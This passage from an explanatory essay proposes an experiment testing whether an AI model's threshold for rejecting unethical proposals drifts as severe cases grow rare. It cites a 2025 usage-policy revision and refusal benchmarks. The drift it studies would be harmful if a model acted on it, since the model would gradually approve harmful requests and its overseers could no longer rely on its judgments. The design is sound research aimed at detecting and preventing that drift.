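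Developers can also openly add to or narrow their written rules. In a revision of its usage policy that took effect in September 2025, Anthropic added detailed prohibitions on using its models to break into computer systems, and explicitly named biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It also replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying material with a narrower one, aimed mainly at deception and the targeting of voters. The additions mostly dealt with dangers that had grown as the models became more capable, and didn't clearly lower the threshold for harm. A single revision can't show a trend, but this one shows that a developer can widen and narrow a harm rule at the same time.

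### An experiment with three kinds of memory

None of this research directly tests whether a capable model's threshold for harm falls as severe cases disappear. Researchers could test this by giving a leading model the task in which Levari's students approved or rejected proposals for scientific studies. They would need several thousand new proposals and people to rate how unethical each one was. The published proposals may not work because the model may have seen them in training. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) is a useful template, with 300 requests at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

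In half the runs, clearly unethical proposals would fall from a third of the total to 4 percent, while in the other half the mix would stay the same. The model would do the task under three conditions.

| Condition | What the model has to go on | What it would mean if the threshold fell only when the mix changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | One proposal at a time | A fault in the experiment, since the model can't know the mix |
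| Past verdicts in view | The last 200 proposals and its verdicts on them | The model judges proposals partly by comparison |
| Retraining | One proposal at a time, after training on its earlier verdicts | Learning from its own verdicts changes its criterion |

In some runs, the model should see the proposals it has already judged but not its verdicts on them. If the threshold fell only when the verdicts were visible, the model might be reacting to how rarely it had said "reject" rather than to how mild the proposals had become. Other runs could label the two answers "1" and "2" to test whether words such as "unethical" keep the threshold stable.

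The researchers would also need some proposals that any competent judge would reject, so that they didn't mistake carelessness for tolerance. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on requests about biological research, included 15 requests for this purpose, with an expected refusal rate of at least 95 percent.

A model can make far more judgments than a student. The researchers would need about 1,600 independent judgments at the start and another 1,600 at the end to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share of ambiguous proposals rejected. In the retraining condition, they should also repeat the whole process perhaps 20 times from the same starting model, because judgments from one retrained model, however many, would show only that model's threshold.

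If the threshold fell under retraining, the researchers could repeat that condition, adding a fixed set of cases that the original human raters had decided. If this stopped the fall, the test cases suggested earlier for human officials could also protect an AI system's threshold, as long as developers included them in every retraining.
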